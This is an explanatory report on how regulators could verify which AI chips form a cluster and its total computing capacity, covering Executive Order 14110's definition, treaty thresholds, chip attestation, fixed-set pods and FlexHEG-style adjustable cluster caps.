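# Verifying which AI chips form a cluster and how much computing capacity they have together

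## What counts as a cluster and what its capacity means

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up nearly all the work of training and running neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, such as the H100, and Google's TPUs. A single chip is too slow to train a large model, so developers join thousands of them into a cluster, and its size largely determines how big a model they can train in a reasonable time. For this reason, policy researchers have drafted treaties that would ban or license clusters above a certain capacity, and for about a year the US government required owners of the largest clusters to report them.

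Enforcing a rule of this kind requires a way to establish which chips connect to one another and how many operations per second they can perform in total, even against the owner's wishes. There are three broad proposals. A manufacturer could set the group of chips at assembly, so that they communicate fast only among themselves. Chips could authenticate one another and admit new members up to a limit. Or inspectors could measure the cluster from outside, without relying on the chips. No publicly known system fully meets this requirement today, though some of the components are on sale.

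### Amounts, rates and links

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A total in FLOP is an amount of arithmetic, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. An H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s (0.989 × 10¹⁵) in the 16-bit number format common in training. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years, or a thousand of them about twelve days.

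Real runs take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes in its estimates of training costs that chips reach half their peak performance. Rules still tend to use the peak, because it follows from the hardware, while actual performance also varies with the software in use. A regulator who wants to know the most a cluster could do also needs the peak figure.

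The links matter almost as much as the chips, since the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results during training. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report that grew out of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call fast communication between chips a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems. Inside one server, an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with the seven other chips, counting both directions. To reach a chip in another server, it typically uses a network port that carries 400 gigabits per second each way, which is 100 gigabytes per second counting both directions, or a ninth as much. Newer designs extend the fast links across a whole rack, so that 72 chips can work almost as one machine, but the racks are still connected by the slower network.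 Connections between buildings are usually slower still, unless there is a lot of fibre between them.

### A cluster as a connected component

The simplest workable definition of a cluster is a set of AI chips connected, directly or through other chips and switches, by links faster than a stated speed. If chip A has such a link to chip B, and B has one to chip C, all three belong to the same cluster, even if no cable runs from A to C. Mathematicians call this a connected component. A verifier can find the whole cluster by starting from any chip in it, adding every chip that chip has a fast link to, and repeating this for each added chip until there are no more to add. The cluster's capacity is then the sum of its chips' peak computing rates.

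This definition is crude. If two halls on one site each hold 60,000 H100s and a single fast cable connects them, they count as one cluster of 120,000 chips. That cluster exceeds 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which neither hall reaches alone, although one cable is poorly suited to training one model across both halls. A cloud provider's data centre may likewise count as a single huge cluster while a thousand customers use it for unrelated work. The definition is deliberately crude so that an inspector needs to check only the wiring. Determining which chips were really working together would require understanding the owner's software.

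A list of a cluster's members is accurate only for the moment it was made, because somebody can unplug the cable between the halls before an inspection and plug it back in afterwards. Membership also depends on the stated link speed. If it is set too high, an owner can build one large working cluster out of slower links and have it count as several small ones. If it is too low, every machine in the building, perhaps every machine on the internet, ends up in the same component.

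### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The best-known official definition comes from Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order covered a cluster if its machines were in a single data centre, were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and together had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023). The second condition means that the machines form a connected component.

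Reaching 10²⁰ FLOP/s takes about 101,000 H100s at 0.989 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. The H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 50,500 are enough at that rate. The order did not name a number format, so readers could reasonably differ by a factor of two on how many H100s a building needed to be covered, though the words "theoretical maximum" favour the smaller count. Either count describes a very large installation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI treaties, puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so 101,000 would draw roughly 100 megawatts.

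The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, but it did not limit that power. Its thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce replaced them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed new ones in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal would have raised the link-speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so two sites with a fast enough connection would have counted as one cluster. A multiplication followed by an addition, which chips perform as a single step, would have counted as two operations, and owners would have excluded the speed-up that chips gain by skipping zeros. The proposal did not specify which number format to use. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies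 exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and a further order, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January, directed officials to review everything agencies had done under it. Nobody has to report a cluster under Executive Order 14110 today, but its definition is still a useful starting point, partly because its weaknesses are easy to see. The order did not specify whether 100 Gbit/s meant one port or all of a machine's ports together. If it meant one port, servers with eight ports of exactly 100 Gbit/s each would not have counted as a cluster.

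Scher and colleagues close that gap in their draft treaty by adding up all the bandwidth between separate servers, and they set the limit much lower, at 25 Gbit/s. They chose this figure because it exceeds what an internet connection outside a data centre provides, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. The American executive order required machines to share a building and have fast links, but the draft treaty requires only one of these, or any other network that lets the chips perform a workload together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building therefore count as one cluster even if no cable joins them. An inspector can check the same-building rule by counting the servers there, which is much easier than tracing cables, but the rule also groups together chips that have nothing to do with one another.

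### Why anyone would cap a cluster

Most treaty proposals mainly target the total amount of arithmetic in a training run, because it tracks the model's capability better than anything else a regulator can measure in advance. But that total builds up over weeks, so checking it means watching the chips the whole time or reconstructing afterwards what they did. The rate at which a cluster can compute is a property of the hardware, even when it is idle. Scher and colleagues use a limit on this rate to back up the limit on the total, because if every unmonitored cluster is small, a forbidden training run on unmonitored hardware becomes too slow to be worth attempting.

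Export control gives a different reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, was based on the observation that training the most advanced models takes large clusters. It aimed to restrict such clusters to places where the risk of diversion was comparatively low. Under the rule as issued, officials would consider the amount of computing power in each licence application. However, a licence governs how many chips a buyer receives, and the concern is how many end up connected. Modest shipments to different firms can later be combined in one building, and the bureau cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. A seller who could guarantee that a batch of chips would never join a cluster above a certain size could offer a condition that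 would still hold after the chips were resold.

The same guarantee would help small users, who make up most of the market by number but raise little concern. O'Gara and colleagues argue that governance should concentrate on the handful of developers who train on something like 100,000 H100s or more, and leave start-ups and academic researchers alone. They also suggest that reliable hardware mechanisms might spare countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries from wider export controls. A university that can show that its chips cannot form more than a modest cluster has a good claim to an exemption, and a stronger one than a university that can only promise this. However, O'Gara and colleagues add that governments would probably need extremely high confidence before rolling back existing controls, and would want other layers of defence even then.

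### Where current proposals set the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for treaties or treaty verification. Four specify thresholds, and the rest focus on verification methods without specifying any. The four are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The table lists their limits and converts the rates into numbers of H100s, using the chip's peak 16-bit rate.

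| Proposal | Training run banned above | Cluster banned above | Cluster licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no limit given | no limit given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | no limit given | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (16 H100s) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,100 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 101,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,010 H100s) |

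The limits range from 16 chips to about 101,000, so no single verification method is likely to suit both ends. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, which fit in two servers, cost about half a million dollars in 2025. A regulator enforcing a limit that low has to deal with a very large number of small owners. At Aguirre's upper limit, the regulator has few owners to watch but has to account for tens of thousands of chips and a building full of switches for each owner.

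Dividing a training limit by a cluster limit gives the shortest time in which a cluster at the limit could carry out a forbidden run. This is 10⁸ seconds (a little over three years) for Miotti and colleagues and 10⁷ seconds (116 days) for Aguirre. Scher and colleagues ban runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, which sixteen H100s would need two years to reach at their 16-bit peak and about four years at half that speed, so their cap works as intended against the largest runs. It is less effective at the lower threshold in the same draft treaty, which requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s at peak could reach that threshold in about a week, so the treaty would have to rely on something other than the cap for runs between the two thresholds.

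The draft limits memory as well as speed. A cluster also comes under monitoring if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, as much as sixteen H100s. The memory limit is meant to make it harder for owners to spread one training run over many clusters that each stay below the cap.

All of these figures are likely to change. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power that dangerous capabilities require, which would push the thresholds down over time. In an emergency, the draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the permitted cluster size immediately, but the change lasts beyond thirty days only if the treaty's Executive Council approves it. The executive order told the Commerce Department to keep its thresholds up to date. A manufacturer that builds a limit permanently into a chip is therefore relying on a number that governments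 expect to revise while the chip is still in use.

### How one chip checks another

Any scheme in which chips certify one another needs some cryptography, and a short exchange between two chips uses most of it. Suppose chip A already belongs to a cluster, and a technician has just cabled chip B to it.

Each chip holds a device key, a secret number that should never leave the chip, and has a matching public key that anyone may know. The chip uses its device key to sign messages. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, but not to forge them. At the factory, the manufacturer uses its own key to sign a certificate, a short statement that the public key belongs to a genuine chip with a certain model and serial number.

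A begins by sending B a fresh random number, the challenge. B's hardware puts the number into a report, together with the chip's identity, its settings and a digital fingerprint of its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip. B signs the report with its device key and sends it back along with the certificate. The signed report is an attestation. A now has four things to check:

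1. The certificate carries a valid signature from the manufacturer, whose public key A has held since it left the factory.
2. The report carries a valid signature that matches the public key in the certificate.
3. The random number in the report is the one A has just sent.
4. The firmware fingerprint appears on a list of approved versions.

If all four hold, the chips repeat the exchange in the other direction and can then agree on a key to encrypt the traffic between them. If any fails, A refuses the connection.

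The random number stops the owner from reusing an old report. Without it, the owner could record B's report, then load altered firmware and replay the recording whenever A asks for a report. Because each challenge uses a new number, the recording contains the wrong one and fails the third check.

No challenge can test the hardware that produced the report. A small circuit on B takes the fingerprint of the firmware before the firmware runs, and protects the device key. This circuit is called the root of trust because every other check depends on it working correctly. An attacker who extracts the device key can use an ordinary computer to sign valid reports for a chip running any firmware, and A will accept them. Some data-centre GPUs on sale today can already produce attestations, so the open question is how well the root of trust resists an attacker who owns the chip and can take it to a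 laboratory.

A successful exchange also establishes little about the cluster. It shows that the holder of B's key answered, with approved firmware. It does not reveal a chip D that the owner has connected to B by some other route, so a regulator who adds up the peak rates of A and B will get the right total for those two chips but leave out D.

### Two kinds of cheating owner

How strong verification mechanisms must be depends on whom they are meant to stop. Some owners would cheat only if they expected to get away with it, such as a cloud company that would lose its chip supply if caught, or a state that wants its rivals to keep observing a treaty. Even a moderate chance of discovery can deter such owners, so a mechanism need not make cheating impossible. A casing that shows visible damage when opened may be enough if inspections are frequent and the penalty is severe.

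Other owners would cheat openly. A government might decide that a treaty no longer serves it, expel the inspectors and immediately cut the casings open. A smuggler also has little reason to hide tampering once the chips are out of reach, because no inspector will check the seals. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that large numbers of AI chips have already reached countries under export control. In these cases, evidence of tampering is useful only if somebody can act on it. Either the chips must stop working when someone attacks them, or breaking the limit must take long enough for other parties to respond.

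The time they have is again the forbidden amount of computation divided by the cluster's speed. Suppose an owner has 10,000 H100s in 625 separate groups of sixteen, and openly defeats the limit by wiring them all together. After the rewiring, the new cluster can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours at its 16-bit peak, or in a little over two days at half that speed. No diplomatic process moves that fast. If the forbidden amount is 10²⁷ FLOP, the same cluster needs more than three years, so a broken seal gives ample warning. A tamper-evident casing might therefore be adequate for Miotti and colleagues' treaty but nearly useless for Scher and colleagues'.

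Proposals do not always make clear which kind of owner they have in mind. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against skilled and well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for chips in monitored facilities, because the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. That works if the operator wants to remain in good standing or if inspectors control the power, but an operator who has chosen to cheat openly will leave it on. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not analyse what happens after someone detects a violation, which is where most of the difficulty lies with this kind of owner.

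## Fixing the set of chips at assembly

The most rigid way to limit a cluster is to fix its membership before the owner receives it. The manufacturer builds a group of chips into one physical unit, called a pod, and sets each chip to accept fast links only from the others in the same pod. Researchers call these chips a fixed set. All other traffic must use a slow connection, so an owner who buys a hundred pods cannot make them work as one large machine, at least with ordinary training methods.

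The idea entered US policy through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that tightened the controls on AI chips. In it, the bureau also asked for technical designs that would keep chips from working together in large numbers, and suggested that it could exempt chips with such designs from the controls. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips, together with their CPUs and network cards, whose data exchange with anything outside the set would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) in at least one direction. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, introduced the term "fixed set" in January 2024. O'Gara and colleagues, Kulp among them, later summarised the design, which has not yet been built, and listed its unsolved problems.

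### How a pod would work

The bureau and O'Gara and colleagues only outline the process, but the missing steps are fairly easy to fill in. At the factory, technicians mount the chips, CPUs and network cards. The manufacturer then collects every chip's public key, signs a single list of them all, and stores a copy in each chip, in memory that nobody can rewrite. This is the pod's member list, and no later message can add to it.

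At start-up, each chip runs the attestation exchange with every chip it is connected to by a fast link, and also checks that the other chip's public key is on the list. Even a genuine chip of the same model, with a valid certificate and approved firmware, fails this check if it comes from another pod.

A check at start-up is not enough, because the owner could move a cable afterwards. The chips therefore have to either encrypt their traffic with keys established at start-up or repeat the challenge at random moments. O'Gara and colleagues consider repeated challenges less secure. They expect that the H100, which has encryption hardware for its connection to the CPU, would need separate encryption hardware for its fast links to other chips.

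When a chip detects an unknown neighbour or altered firmware, it could refuse the link, which makes the extra chip useless and leaves the rest of the pod running. O'Gara and colleagues want a harsher response, in which chips stop working, so that the owner can't keep trying to tamper with the pod without penalty. But a technician's mistake could then disable a pod of 256 H100s, worth around $8 million if sixteen H100s cost $500,000. Manufacturers would want some way to revive a disabled pod, and attackers would then try to imitate it.

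The slow connection to the outside needs separate enforcement. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner could bypass the fast links by sending data from a chip to its CPU, and from there to chips elsewhere. This route would be slower than a direct link, and a manufacturer could slow it further to deter its use. It would be safer to close every route out of the pod except through a network card that holds its own device key and limits the traffic. This is presumably why the bureau's example includes the CPUs and network cards in the set.

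### Why the capacity is easy to count

A pod's capacity is the number of chips on its list multiplied by each chip's peak rate. For 256 H100s, this is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in the 16-bit format. The manufacturer knows this figure on the day of sale and can print it on a certificate. As long as the protection holds, the capacity can only decrease, as chips fail.

Fixing the set of chips at assembly has an advantage over any scheme that has to discover a cluster's size while the cluster is running. O'Gara and colleagues explain that no single component can detect the whole cluster, because a CPU can detect only the connections of its own server, and a network card or switch only the devices directly attached to it. A pod doesn't need such a component, because each chip compares its neighbours with a list, and these local checks together limit the pod's size.

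The limit also works without an internet connection and stays with the hardware after resale. No instruction sent to the chips can raise it, so an attacker can't raise it by forging one, as they might with an adjustable cap. A regulator who does not trust the factory's records could obtain a signed copy of the pod's list from the pod itself, although O'Gara and colleagues consider remote attestation of a pod's integrity an open problem.

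Whether a row of pods legally counts as one cluster depends on the rule. A limit of 1 GB/s is 8 Gbit/s, well below the link-speed thresholds in Executive Order 14110 (100 Gbit/s) and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (25 Gbit/s). If the limit applies in both directions, the links between pods do not make them one cluster under either threshold. But the draft treaty's same-building rule would still make them one cluster, so the treaty would need an exception for pods. Otherwise, their owners would gain nothing from accepting the restriction.

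### What a limit of 1 GB/s prevents

Suppose two pods of 256 H100s train one model with 70 billion parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. In the usual method, each pod processes its own share of the training text, and the pods then average their updates before the next step. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment. If each pod's share is four million tokens per step, the arithmetic takes about 13 seconds at half the peak rate. At two bytes per parameter, the updates total 140 gigabytes and take 140 seconds to send at 1 GB/s. The chips would spend about nine-tenths of their time waiting, and the two pods together would be much slower than one alone. The obvious way to reduce the waiting is low-communication training, in which pods exchange updates rarely or in compressed form.

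The bureau asked for a limit in only one direction. That is enough to slow the whole exchange, because each pod has to both send its own updates and receive those of the others. If the limit is on outgoing data, the pod can still load training data quickly and send short answers to users. Backups become less convenient, because the full training state of the 70-billion-parameter model is about a terabyte and would take a quarter of an hour to copy out. A pod would therefore probably need its own storage.

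None of this limits what a single pod can do by itself. At peak performance, 256 H100s would take about 46 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training runs. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP, the level at which Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would ban them, would take about 125 years. The bureau's example would be far too permissive for Scher and colleagues' treaty and stricter than necessary for the other two.

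### Slowing every chip's links

Fixing the set of chips is different from limiting the link speed of each chip, which the United States has tried. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* explains that the controls of October 2022 applied only to chips whose links carried at least 600 GB/s in total, counting both directions, and whose performance score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, so the H100, at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores about 15,800.

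Nvidia could therefore keep the chips' arithmetic speed the same and slow down only the links between them. It cut the link speed of the A100, the H100's predecessor, from 600 to 400 GB/s and sold the slower chip in China as the A800. The H800 was the corresponding version of the H100, with links about half as fast, according to a Reuters source cited in Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*. SemiAnalysis judged that these versions performed nearly identically to the originals in actual AI applications, and estimated that hundreds of thousands were shipped to China.

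In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) announced that it would drop "interconnect bandwidth" as a criterion. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that criterion, according to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. A performance score of 4,800 was now enough on its own to bring a data-centre chip under control, so sales of the A800 and H800 to China needed a licence (TechSpot, *Nvidia stock falls after US government restricts export of H800, A800*). The bureau also added a threshold for performance density, so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining many smaller chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved to case-by-case review for some chip exports to China, with thresholds for the performance score and memory speed, which are also properties of a single chip.

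The 600 GB/s criterion could not limit the size of a cluster, because a chip below it could still have the ordinary network port through which servers connect to one another. Slower links inside the server made each chip somewhat less useful, but an owner could connect as many chips as before.

DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the best-known example. DeepSeek reported that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s. This figure is the company's own, but it is consistent with the others it reported. DeepSeek said the main training run took 2.66 million chip-hours, which is 54 days on 2,048 chips, and used 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. At six operations per parameter and token, that makes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip would have averaged about a third of the H100's 16-bit peak. That rate is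 believable and gives no reason to suspect a much larger cluster.

If the H800 has the same 16-bit peak as the H100, the cluster's capacity was about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, twice the level at which Aguirre would require a licence. Under the bureau's example, the same 2,048 chips would have come as eight separate pods. The model has 671 billion parameters, so exchanging a full set of 16-bit updates at 1 GB/s would have taken more than twenty minutes. Both the H800 and the pod have restricted bandwidth, but only the pod's restriction distinguishes traffic inside a permitted group from traffic beyond it.

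### Whether a 72-chip rack is already a pod

Racks of 72 chips, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, are a lot like pods, because their fast links stop at the edge of the rack and customers already buy the rack whole. 72 H100s would have a peak capacity of 7.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and the chips in these racks are newer and faster. A manufacturer that wanted to sell fixed sets could start from this design instead of persuading customers to accept an unfamiliar one.

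The problem is how much data can leave the rack. Nvidia builds these racks so that customers can join many of them into one cluster. If each of the 72 chips has a network port like the H100's, at 50 GB/s each way, the rack can send out 3,600 GB/s, which is 3,600 times the bureau's limit, not counting any separate ports on the CPUs for storage and management. The set of chips in a rack can also change, because technicians repair the racks by swapping trays that each hold several chips.

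To turn such a rack into a pod, the manufacturer would have to lock the chips to one another and remove or throttle nearly all of the outside network. The biggest customers could not train their largest models on these pods, so the pod would have to be a separate product for other buyers, perhaps with the same boards and cooling.

### Replacing chips that fail

Chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to swap them regularly, which O'Gara and colleagues identify as a particular challenge for fixed sets. In an ordinary cluster, a technician can replace a broken chip with any working one, but the other chips in a pod would reject the replacement.

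One way to deal with failed chips is to include spares from the beginning. If, for example, 2% of chips failed each year, independently of one another, a pod of 256 would lose about 20 over four years. To have a 98% chance that 256 still work at the end, the manufacturer would need to install about 32 spares, or an eighth more chips. A pod of 16 would need four spares for the same chance, or a quarter more, because the share of chips that fail varies more in a small group. Spares would therefore raise the price by the largest percentage under the strictest limits on pod size.

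Spare chips also complicate the count. If the owner can switch on the spares while all the other chips still work, the larger pod has the capacity of 288 chips. A regulator can count every spare from the start, which is simple but penalises the owner for making the pod more reliable. Otherwise, the pod has to keep each spare off until another chip has been permanently retired, and the firmware needs a trustworthy way to distinguish a dead chip from one that the owner has disconnected.

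The other answer is authorised re-pairing, in which the owner returns the failed chip and the manufacturer signs a new list with the replacement's key in place of the failed chip's. The remaining chips adopt the new list if its signature is valid and it is no longer than the old one. However, an owner could report a healthy chip as broken and install the new list on only half of the pod. That half would accept the replacement, while the other half would still accept the supposedly broken chip. Since the two halves also accept each other, the pod would have grown by one chip, and the owner could do this again.

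To prevent this, the manufacturer could number the lists and have chips refuse any neighbour whose list has a different number. It could also require the old chip to be returned before it authorises a new one. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether such updates can be made secure. Re-pairing also gives up part of the original advantage, because somebody now holds a signing key that can change the set of chips after sale.

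### Choosing the size and finding buyers

The manufacturer has to choose a pod's size long before anyone knows which size is right. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that building adequate hardware security into AI chips would take 18 months to four years. That estimate is for a security module that keeps a chip from working unless its firmware is valid, not for a complete pod, but a pod would need similar protection. The pods would then stay in use for years, and nobody could resize the ones already sold if governments revised the limit.

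A limit expressed as a number of chips also goes out of date with each chip generation. When a new chip is twice as fast, a pod of 256 has twice the capacity. The manufacturer would have to calculate the number of chips from a limit in FLOP/s. A limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would allow 101 H100s but only about 50 chips that are twice as fast.

Small pods restrict inference as well as training. A pod of sixteen H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The pod could not hold the model unless the owner compressed it.

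Fixing the set at assembly is also difficult because data centres arrange their networks differently and, as O'Gara and colleagues note, combine equipment from several suppliers. Chip designers often don't build the servers their chips go into, so either they would have to take over assembly or many server factories would need the power to pair chips. Each of those factories would be another place where someone could be bribed to sign an oversized list. Cloud providers would also lose some flexibility, since they could divide a pod among small customers but could not combine two pods for a customer who needs 300 chips.

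Buyers will accept all this only if they get something in return. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, suggested easier export terms. An exception in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion let a firm in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga proposed cutting this limit to 200 for countries with a high risk of smuggling, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. He listed fixed sets among his examples of such features, but warned that some of them might need years of research and development. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

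His figures still show which firms might want pods. A firm could import 200 ordinary H100s a year and connect them however it liked, or take six pods with 1,536 chips in total. The pods are clearly better for a firm that serves models to customers or runs many small experiments. For a firm that wants to train one large model, a 256-chip pod is larger than the cluster of 200 ordinary chips it could build in the first year, but smaller than the cluster of 400 it could build by the second. Burga would not have offered China or Russia this choice, because he thought a determined state might defeat any such mechanism.

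## Letting chips admit one another under an adjustable limit

The main alternative to a pod is to let chips form clusters after sale, under a limit that can be changed. O'Gara and colleagues call this an adjustable cap. Each chip has a secure cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Each chip also has a limit on how many others it may communicate with, and only a trusted body such as a regulator can authorise a change to that limit. The chip checks the limit periodically and, if it has been lowered, restricts or shuts down its connections to comply.

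This approach would avoid most of the practical problems of pods. Server makers could assemble the chips as they do now, and cloud providers could combine them for large customers. If a government revised the limit, the new limit could apply to chips already in use.

Replacing failed chips would also be easier. *Part II* of a series of reports on verification hardware (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 256 H100s would be interrupted about once a week. If an interruption required a new chip, the operator could form the cluster again with a working replacement.

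However, a limit on each chip's connections does not limit the size of the cluster. A common way to average updates during training arranges the chips in a ring, where each chip sends data to one neighbour and receives data from the other. If the limit counts only direct exchanges, allowing each chip two connections would permit a ring of any length. To cap the whole cluster, the chips need a shared member list and a limit on the total.

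### The FlexHEG rule for maximum cluster size

In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a rule of this kind as part of FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). In their design, each AI chip shares a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor that outsiders can audit. All data going to or from the chip passes through this processor, which can block or encrypt it. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the chip permanently stops working.

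The guarantee processor runs firmware that authorised parties can update, so it could enforce many kinds of rules. A maximum cluster size is among the simplest that Petrie and colleagues discuss. It works as follows:

1. By default, a chip communicates with other chips only at very low bandwidth, which makes it hard to use for any job that doesn't fit on one chip.
2. A user who wants a cluster asks a set of chips to form one. The chips check with one another that they all agree on which chips belong to it.
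3. They also check that the total capacity of these chips, in FLOP/s, is below a threshold.
4. After that, any traffic between the cluster and the outside still has to stay at very low bandwidth.

The second and third steps assume that every chip has the same list and that every chip's stated speed is correct, neither of which is easy to guarantee.

The rule makes an exception for fast outgoing traffic that only the same cluster can decrypt, so that owners can make quick backups. The guarantee processor might also lift the limits for a workload that a regulator has signed, such as running a model known to be safe. The bandwidth limit might be an average over several days, so that users can quickly load data at the start of a job and remove the results at the end.

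Limiting the average rate is convenient but weaker than limiting the rate at every moment. An average limit of 1 GB/s over three days lets a cluster send out about 260 terabytes, which sixteen H100s with one network port each could send in under six minutes. An owner with two clusters could use the same allowance to exchange the 140 gigabytes of updates for a 70-billion-parameter model every 140 seconds. Each exchange would take a fraction of a second, so the chips would barely wait.

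Re-forming clusters creates another loophole, because chips can carry data in their memory. Suppose two clusters of sixteen H100s exchange eight chips each. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the exchange moves up to 640 gigabytes in each direction, which would take more than ten minutes at the permitted 1 GB/s. If the clusters can re-form within a minute, the owner can move data about ten times as fast as permitted, and can do so repeatedly. The rule as written does not address this. The guarantee processor could close the loophole by wiping the memory of any chip that changes clusters, or by counting its contents against the bandwidth allowance.

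Petrie and colleagues suggest two ways to choose the limit. One is to set it low enough that nobody could feasibly carry out the training run a government wants to prevent by using many small clusters. This requires estimating how much the slow links between clusters would hinder the run. They recommend a cautious estimate, to allow for better algorithms.

The other way starts from existing chips that have no guarantee processor. If anyone can build a cluster of a certain size from those, limiting new chips to smaller clusters achieves little. For example, limiting clusters of new chips to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would not stop DeepSeek from training another model like DeepSeek-V3 on the H800s it already has.

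### Who can change the limit

A chip has to reject forged instructions that would raise its limit. It can check a digital signature, but then whoever holds the signing key controls every chip. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require signatures from several parties, for example five out of seven. They suggest that changing a number within a preset range could need fewer signatures than installing a new version of the whole system. The cluster limit could be such a number.

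Lowering the limit is harder than raising it because the owner has no reason to install the update. The proposed solution is to require a licence that expires. Each licence specifies the oldest firmware version the chip may run, and the guarantee processor stops the chip if the licence has expired or the firmware is older than that version. Licences can arrive on any medium, so the chips do not need an internet connection.

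If licences last three months, an owner could ignore a lower limit for up to three months, which is too long for the thirty-day emergency changes in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. If licences expired evenly over that period, only a third of the chips would have to apply such a change within thirty days. Shorter licences would help but mean more work for operators. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through a data diode, a connection that physically carries data in only one direction, so that no data can leak out.

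Compulsory updates would also let regulators impose any rule they liked. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners could always be allowed to return their chips to a baseline set of rules, which might limit only the size of clusters. An owner who disliked a new rule could then avoid it by giving up large clusters.

This safeguard makes the limit less adjustable. If owners can always return to a baseline of 256 chips, no later update can force them below 256, so somebody still has to choose one number years in advance, as with a pod. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a baseline that is too permissive weakens governance, while one that is too strict is almost the same as having no baseline. They also point out that nobody can fix a security flaw in the baseline firmware without the users' cooperation.

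### How the chips exchange keys

The maximum cluster size rule needs a way to keep other chips out of the cluster's fast traffic. Petrie and Aarne would encrypt that traffic so that only approved chips can read it. The physical wiring then matters much less, because a chip plugged into the same switch without the right keys can neither read the traffic nor send anything that the members will accept.

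They use two kinds of encryption. Public-key encryption lets anyone who knows a chip's public key send it a secret, but it is slow. AES-GCM, a standard method that also lets the receiver detect any change to the data, is fast but needs the sender and the receiver to hold the same secret key. The chips therefore use public keys only to distribute temporary secret keys, called session keys, and AES-GCM for everything else. The process has seven steps:

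1. The operator declares a graph showing which devices may send data to which others, with a unique ID for each device. Permission for A to send to B does not give B permission to send to A.
2. The guarantee processor at each device reads the graph and lists the IDs of all the devices to which it needs to send data.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices, either from an external authority, which also has to approve the connections, or from a table stored locally.
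4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved receiver and sends each one its copy.
6. Each receiver decrypts the session keys it has received. It can also check that it has approval to communicate with the senders.
7. It loads the approved session keys into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

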